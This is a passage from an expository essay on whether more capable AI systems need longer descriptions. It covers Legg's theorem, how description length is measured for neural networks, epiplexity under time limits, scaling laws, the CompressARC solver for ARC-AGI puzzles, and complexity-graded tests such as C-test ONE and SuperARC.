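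Each number takes roughly as many bits as the divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities. Where the two agree, almost any candidate will do, so the record is very short even if the text is unpredictable. In terms of the accounting rule, the method replaces the original data with data that have a much shorter description and train a similar network.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on networks with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens of text or image data. Their method needed 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. The complete descriptions used less than 4 bits per parameter, while the prequential ones were longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-efficient ratio, the descriptions used about 1 bit per parameter. This figure may not apply to Llama 3 8B, which was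 trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

Parameter count was a poor guide to description length. When Qiu and colleagues compared networks with the same prediction error, the larger ones had shorter descriptions, even as the parameter count grew a hundredfold. Description length also depended on the training data. After 5 billion tokens, networks trained on random strings had very short descriptions, those trained on images had longer ones, and those trained on text had the longest.

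These lengths are calculated without producing the list of numbers, because producing it could require an enormous number of candidates for each batch. They describe the student rather than the teacher, so describing an existing model this way requires first training a student to imitate it. The description can only grow during training. If a network learns something early and later forgets it, the bits used to learn it remain in the list, so the finished network's true complexity may be even lower than the calculated length.

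## What the theory implies for scaling AI systems

Legg's theorem implies that powerful agents need long descriptions, and an AI model's description consists mostly of its parameters, but the theorem does not by itself show that more powerful models must have more parameters. That would follow if a powerful model had to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity and if the number of parameters measured description length, and neither holds for present systems. However, the theorem allows predictors unlimited computation, and agents with less computation sometimes need much longer descriptions than it requires.

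### The argument that models must grow

Suppose a company replaces a model of 10 billion parameters with one of 100 billion, and the new model solves more problems. At 16 bits per parameter, the old model's weights take 1.6 × 10^11 bits, so it cannot cover a complexity level much above that. But the theorem guarantees failure only on sequences like the text made by always choosing the word to which the old model assigns the lowest probability, and no customer needs such text. The problems that only the new model solves may all have short solutions.

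The number of parameters is also a poor measure of description length. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks had shorter descriptions than smaller ones with the same prediction error. Wan (2025), in *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws*, notes that a network with 10,000 parameters is very simple if they all equal 1.

The argument does work for recalling arbitrary facts. A model that must reproduce a trillion random binary digits without outside help has to store about a trillion bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, this takes about 500 billion parameters, which a model doesn't need if it can look the digits up in a database.

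Parameters also affect how much a model computes. Finzi and colleagues use the standard estimate that a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token when running, and about six when training. The company's new model therefore does ten times as much computation per token as the old one. Its better results could come from the extra storage, the extra computation or both.

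### Predictors with limited computation

Legg states that his bound also holds for measures of complexity that count running time, memory or other resources, as long as reversing a single bit adds little complexity. The diagonal sequence is then only slightly more complex than its predictor, so the original proof still works. The claim is correct, but the bound doesn't always require a long program. Under Levin's Kt, for example, a short program can meet the bound by running for a very long time.

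A fixed time limit gives a stricter result. Let a predictor of L bits take at most s steps per digit, and let it keep its working memory from one digit to the next. Its diagonal sequence then has a program of at most L + c bits, which takes s steps per digit and a few more to reverse the guess. If the predictor learns every sequence that some program of at most n bits can print at this speed, then

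L ≥ n − c.

A predictor with no more time per digit than the programs that generate its data therefore needs a long description, even though all the sequences are quick to compute. The predictor in Legg's Lemma 6.2 can be short because it runs for far longer than those programs.

A moderate amount of extra time is enough to avoid it. Suppose a short predictor can do ten digits' worth of a candidate program's work in the time one new digit takes to arrive. It runs the first candidate from the beginning until it catches up with the data, guessing 0 in the meantime. It then uses the candidate's output as its predictions, and moves on to the next candidate if a prediction is wrong or the program is too slow. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before a right one, so the errors eventually stop.

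But there are about 2^1001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, and the predictor may have to try most of them. It could process something like 10^300 digits before it settles on one that works. Legg's definition of learning allows this delay because it requires only eventual success. A system that must succeed in a practical amount of time may have to contain information that a slower learner could work out.

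### A short key that no feasible search can find

For example, suppose a cipher encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key, as JAX's random-number generator does, and the first bit of each encrypted block becomes the next bit of a sequence. If the cipher takes 10,000 bits to describe and the key has 128 bits, the sequence has a complexity of at most 10,128 bits, up to an additive constant. A predictor that contains the key is short, fast and always correct.

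A predictor with unlimited time doesn't need to be given the key. After seeing 160 digits, it can try all 2^128 keys and keep those that reproduce the data. If the cipher's output behaves like coin tosses, each wrong key matches with probability 2^−160, so the chance that any wrong key matches is about one in four billion. The 160 digits therefore almost certainly determine the key, but trying every key at 10^18 keys per second would take about 10 trillion years.

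Finzi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random key into n digits. For any observer whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, the output contains more than n − 2 − nε bits of randomness, where ε is a negligibly small advantage over guessing. Its epiplexity, the length of the best predictor within the time limit, is at most a constant plus nε. Such an observer would therefore find a million digits of output almost completely random and learn almost nothing from them.

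Their definition of a pseudorandom generator also allows the observer to store extra information of similarly limited length, as long as it doesn't depend on the key. Adding parameters or collecting more digits therefore doesn't help an observer who lacks the key, while one who has the 128-bit key can solve the problem immediately.

This theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, because pseudorandom generators can't exist without them. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on them, but nobody has proved that they exist. The theorem also concerns what happens as keys get longer, so it doesn't establish the security of any particular 128-bit cipher.

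The missing key differs from the count h in Legg's predictor because the data determine the key, whereas no amount of data from the sequence can supply h. But an agent with limited time can't do the computation needed to extract the key, so it still has to get the key from somewhere else.

Suppose an agent has to predict a million encrypted sequences, each with its own random 128-bit key. A short program could predict them all by searching for the keys if it had unlimited time, but an agent with limited time has to store about 128 million bits, unless someone gives it the keys later. The length Legg's predictors require depends on the hardest sequence and barely on the number of sequences, whereas the length a time-limited agent requires can grow in proportion to the number of unrelated secrets. This is a better reason than Legg's theorem to expect that a practical agent with very broad abilities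 needs a long description.

Finzi and colleagues also measured how missing input bits affect trained networks. They applied four steps of rule 30, one of the cellular automata they had studied, to a row of 32 cells. A network had to predict the result with the first h cells hidden. The prediction error approached h bits, the best possible value, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with a network that enumerates all 2^h possibilities and eliminates those that disagree with the digits it has received.

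### Storing patterns to save computation

Part of an encryption key is of little use, but in many other problems each extra piece of stored knowledge saves some work. A pupil who knows only how to add has less to remember than one who has memorised the multiplication table, but takes longer to multiply.

Finzi and colleagues saw the same trade-off with rule 54, which produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. They trained some networks to predict a later row directly and others to write out each row in between. With little training computation, the direct networks did better, and their estimated description length grew as training computation increased. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning more of the patterns and the outcomes of their collisions. Above a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out every row suddenly did better, with a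 much shorter description. They had probably learned to apply the rule one step at a time.

A capable predictor can therefore have a longer description than the process that generates its data, because it has too little time to run that process. In that case, more computation can make the best predictor shorter. Finzi and colleagues consider this shortening unusual. For natural data and realistic amounts of computation, they expect extra computation to reveal more structure, which makes the best predictor longer.

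The proven results are much weaker than what these experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist, some data sources have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. They acknowledge that this bound is far below the growth they see with some natural data. No theorem shows that a good time-limited predictor of ordinary text must be billions of bits long.

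### How much time learning can save

Achille and Soatto study the same trade-off in terms of search. They point out that their theorem linking speed to shared information follows by simple algebra from their definition of search time. The harder question is how much information the data and the solution can share.

Suppose one process q generates both the training data and the new tasks, with each example independent of the others. Past data can help only by revealing something about q. Achille and Soatto conclude that the logarithm of the speed-up is at most K(q). One of their formulas gives this as an equality, but the derivation supports only an upper limit. If q is simple, the benefit of learning soon stops growing. Because language models have kept improving, Achille and Soatto infer that the process behind real data has effectively unlimited complexity.

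This inference is doubtful for two reasons. First, the limit applies to a logarithm, so even for a 1,000-bit process it allows learning to make a solver up to 2^1000 times faster, far more than any practical improvement. Second, the limit holds for an ideal compressor with unlimited time, and real models can exceed it. Suppose a 128-bit key generates a table of a million digits, which appears in both the training data and the solutions. The process has a short description, but a model that cannot find the key saves about a million bits by memorising the table. Continued improvement therefore doesn't show that the world is complex, since the world could also be simple but require a great deal of computation. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a simulation of the basic laws of physics might describe natural data briefly, although no physical observer could run it.

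Achille and Soatto obtain a scaling law for speed by assuming a generalised form of Hilberg's law. In its original form, the law says that the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of text, each n tokens long, grows in proportion to n^β. They cite a value for β of about 0.8 for natural language. For a solution of T tokens and a much longer training set of n tokens, their formula is

log₂(speed-up) ≈ T^β − βT / n^(1−β).

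The table applies it to a solution of 10,000 tokens.

| Training tokens | Logarithm of the speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,080 |
| 1 billion | 1,458 |
| 1 trillion | 1,553 |
| No limit | 1,585 |

Each thousandfold increase in data reduces the remaining gap to about a quarter of its size. In a version of the formula where memory is the limiting factor, halving the gap takes about 16 times as much memory. By this account, more data and more parameters both help, but with diminishing returns for any given length of solution, and longer solutions benefit from more of both.

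The formula follows from the generalised law, but nobody has proved that law for real data. Achille and Soatto show only that it holds for one source, which they describe as quite artificial. The source has an endless list of fixed, random yes-or-no facts, some of which appear in its output far more often than others. A learner has to memorise each fact separately, as it would with the keys. Achille and Soatto also acknowledge that their estimate of 100,000 training tokens for solutions of this length is far too low for a model that starts from nothing.

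The prediction that a model with enough computation will learn less and search more is a conjecture, illustrated with a sketched curve instead of measurements. It is plausible for tasks where answers can be checked, but a search of 2^1585 steps is not a realistic alternative to learning, so present systems are unlikely to have anywhere near enough computation for this on hard tasks.

### Parameters

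Researchers have found two kinds of scaling law for language models. Prediction error falls as parameters, data and training computation increase, and performance improves as a model does more computation while answering. Wan argues that both kinds of scaling work by adding execution steps, which bring the model closer to conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one object when given another. Extra parameters add steps to each token, and extra intermediate tokens add steps to each answer.

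Wan presents a theorem that some transformer, the usual design for language models, converges on this complexity as the number of steps grows. This is possible in principle because description complexity is limit-computable. But training won't necessarily find such a transformer just because one exists. A limit also doesn't give a rate of convergence, so we can't use it to predict how much a tenfold increase in parameters will help. The claim about scaling laws is an interpretation, and Wan labels the paper preliminary. The claim is probably right about computation, but it doesn't cover the factual knowledge that extra parameters can store.

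The first kind of scaling law often takes the form that Finzi and colleagues use:

loss = E + (N/N₀)^(−α) + (D/D₀)^(−β).

The loss is the average prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other values to experimental results. This β is not the one in Hilberg's law. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term and leave the others unchanged. Each further tenfold increase in parameters, with the same training data, would therefore reduce the loss by less than the one before.

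This is good evidence that adding parameters helps within the range of the experiments. It doesn't show that the added parameters are necessary, because the formula describes one way of building and training models. A better design could reach the same loss with fewer parameters. Developers mostly keep the parameter counts of leading closed models secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the latest models improved because they are larger.

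### Data

The same formula gives an estimate of how much structure a model can extract from a dataset. Finzi and colleagues calculate that, as computation increases without limit, the estimated epiplexity of a dataset of D tokens approaches a value proportional to D^(1−β). If β were 0.3, ten times as much data would contain about five times as much learnable structure. A model that makes the best use of more data would then have a longer description, as in the growth argument. The estimate is weaker than a bound because it depends on the fitted curve and on an approximate method of measuring description length. It also does not show how many parameters should hold the information.

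The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of up to 160 million parameters on at most 5 billion tokens of web text, chess games or small images. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact values of pixels. Estimates based on published scaling laws, for a trillion tokens and 10^25 operations, also ranked text highest and images lowest. This could help explain why training on text gives models such broad abilities, although high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful elsewhere.

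Even the order of the data can change what a model learns. One version of a chess dataset listed each game's moves and then the final position, while another put the position first. K is practically the same for both, since a short program converts one into the other. But working out the moves from the final position is much harder for a network than the reverse. Epiplexity was higher for the networks trained with the position first. After further training, these networks were as good as the others at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side had the advantage.

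Generated data can also help a time-limited learner, but a network trained on them is still subject to Legg's bound. Achille and Soatto mention an attempt to learn Solomonoff's prior by sampling programs and training networks on their output. If a pseudorandom generator selects the programs, the sampling code, the seed and the time limits describe the entire training set. By the accounting rule for learning, the trained network then also has a short description, so it cannot cover a high level of complexity, even with a trillion parameters. It could still become much faster at recognising common patterns.

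### Computation while answering

Additional computation can improve a system while adding little or nothing to the length of its description. Raising the reasoning limit from a thousand tokens to a million adds about ten bits. Wan cites work by Snell and colleagues in 2024 and OpenAI's o1 model as evidence that such increases improve results in mathematics, programming and logic.

A very small model tested on the well-known ARC-AGI-1 puzzles gives a clearer test, because we know its training data and parameters exactly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) built CompressARC, a solver that looks for a short program that prints the whole puzzle. The program must reproduce the known grids exactly but can fill in the missing one in any way. By Occam's razor,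 the shortest program should fill it in correctly.

Searching all programs would take too long, so CompressARC uses a fixed program template. The template generates random numbers from one seed, passes them through a small neural network and uses a second seed to correct the grids it produces. Training adjusts the network to reduce the estimated length of the two seeds, which Liao and Gu treat as a guide to the length of the whole program. CompressARC never finds the actual seeds, because that could take exponential time.

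The network has 76,000 parameters. It starts from random values on every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, for 2,000 steps or about 20 minutes. CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, and its accuracy rose as it received more computation. Liao and Gu compare it with other methods, each with two guesses per puzzle:

| Method | Training data | Puzzles | Score |
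|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | All | 0% |
| Brute-force search over rules | None | Private evaluation | 40% |
| U-Net, a standard image network | The puzzle itself | Public evaluation | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | Public evaluation | 20% |
| Simplified version of HRM, another neural network | Test puzzles | Public evaluation | 31% |

CompressARC's parameters add almost nothing to the length of its description, because its code generates them anew for each puzzle. A short program with 20 minutes of computation can therefore solve some puzzles that seem to require broad experience. The brute-force search also supports this, although its score comes from a different set of puzzles.

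People supplied some of the knowledge in these programs. Liao and Gu designed their network to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike, and used the training puzzles to improve the design. The U-Net, which also trained only on the target puzzle, solved almost nothing. A design like Liao and Gu's takes few bits to describe compared with a large model's weights, but people had to know which design to choose.

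Large models do far better. Liao and Gu cite a score of 87.5% for a system based on a language model, and the ARC Prize Foundation reports 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026). These scores come from different sets of puzzles, but the gap is too large for that to explain. The scores don't show that doing this well requires a large model, because these systems also have far more training data and computation. CompressARC shows that training on other puzzles isn't always necessary, but it doesn't show that a short program can match the best systems with a practical amount of computation.

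The number of reasoning tokens a model uses does not reliably measure how much computation a puzzle needs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

### Tests that grade problems by complexity

Algorithmic information theory can also grade the difficulty of the problems that AI systems solve. In the C-test, introduced in 1998, the test-taker predicts the next letter in a sequence. A small program generates each sequence, and the shortest program found by exhaustive search determines the sequence's difficulty. The test excludes ambiguous sequences such as a, b, b, c, c, where the next letter could be c, if the nth letter appears n times, or d, if every letter after the first appears twice.

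*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes C-test ONE, a new version of the C-test that uses a language model as the reference machine. A program is a hint in ordinary language, such as "chemical elements", that enables the model to continue a sequence. A hint counts for more bits when the model assigns it a lower probability given the sequence. A sequence's difficulty, a form of Levin's Kt, is the smallest bit count among the hints found plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the model processes.

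The main reference machine was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. An automated process generated 151 sequences, of which 107 gave consistent results. Based on Qwen3-14B's probabilities, 71 of these were unambiguous, and the model could continue 51 of those with a hint. Twelve models then had three attempts to give the next five terms of each sequence correctly.

Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 across all models. For the ten of the twelve models covered by Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, ability on the test had a correlation of 0.76 with index score. The fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, fell below one third at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest sequence had a difficulty of 380 bits. A fairly weak model can thus certify problems that are too hard for much stronger ones,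 because it only has to follow a hint rather than find it.

The results support complexity as a measure of difficulty, but they don't establish that running time matters. The description length of the hint alone gave a correlation of −0.78, and even that of the visible part of the sequence gave −0.68. Few sequences were at the upper end of the scale. The difficulty also depends on the reference machine. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, could certify only 32 sequences and gave them higher difficulties.

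A blind search for a 190-bit solution could take about 2^190 steps, which no computer could perform, so the difficulties don't estimate how long the models searched. A model that solves such a problem must have knowledge that makes the right pattern much easier to guess, or there must be a shorter hint that the automated process missed. The first explanation fits the tradeoff between stored knowledge and search, and the second is always possible because nobody can compute the shortest description.

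SuperARC, another test based on algorithmic complexity, gave less favourable results. When researchers asked language models for the pattern behind a sequence, the models mostly returned the equivalent of an instruction to print the sequence. Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses mostly binary sequences, which exclude the cultural knowledge that language models have, and that it doesn't rule out alternative continuations. These objections are fair if the aim is to measure overall ability, but SuperARC may still be the better test of whether a model can find a short rule without relevant knowledge.

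Neither test measures the description length of the model that takes it. In C-test ONE, OLMo-2-7B did no better than Qwen2.5-1.5B, despite having several times as many parameters. Both scored far below the commercial models, but those also differ in their training and in how much they compute before answering. To find out whether solving harder problems requires a model with a longer description, researchers would have to vary the information in a model's weights while keeping its computation fixed.
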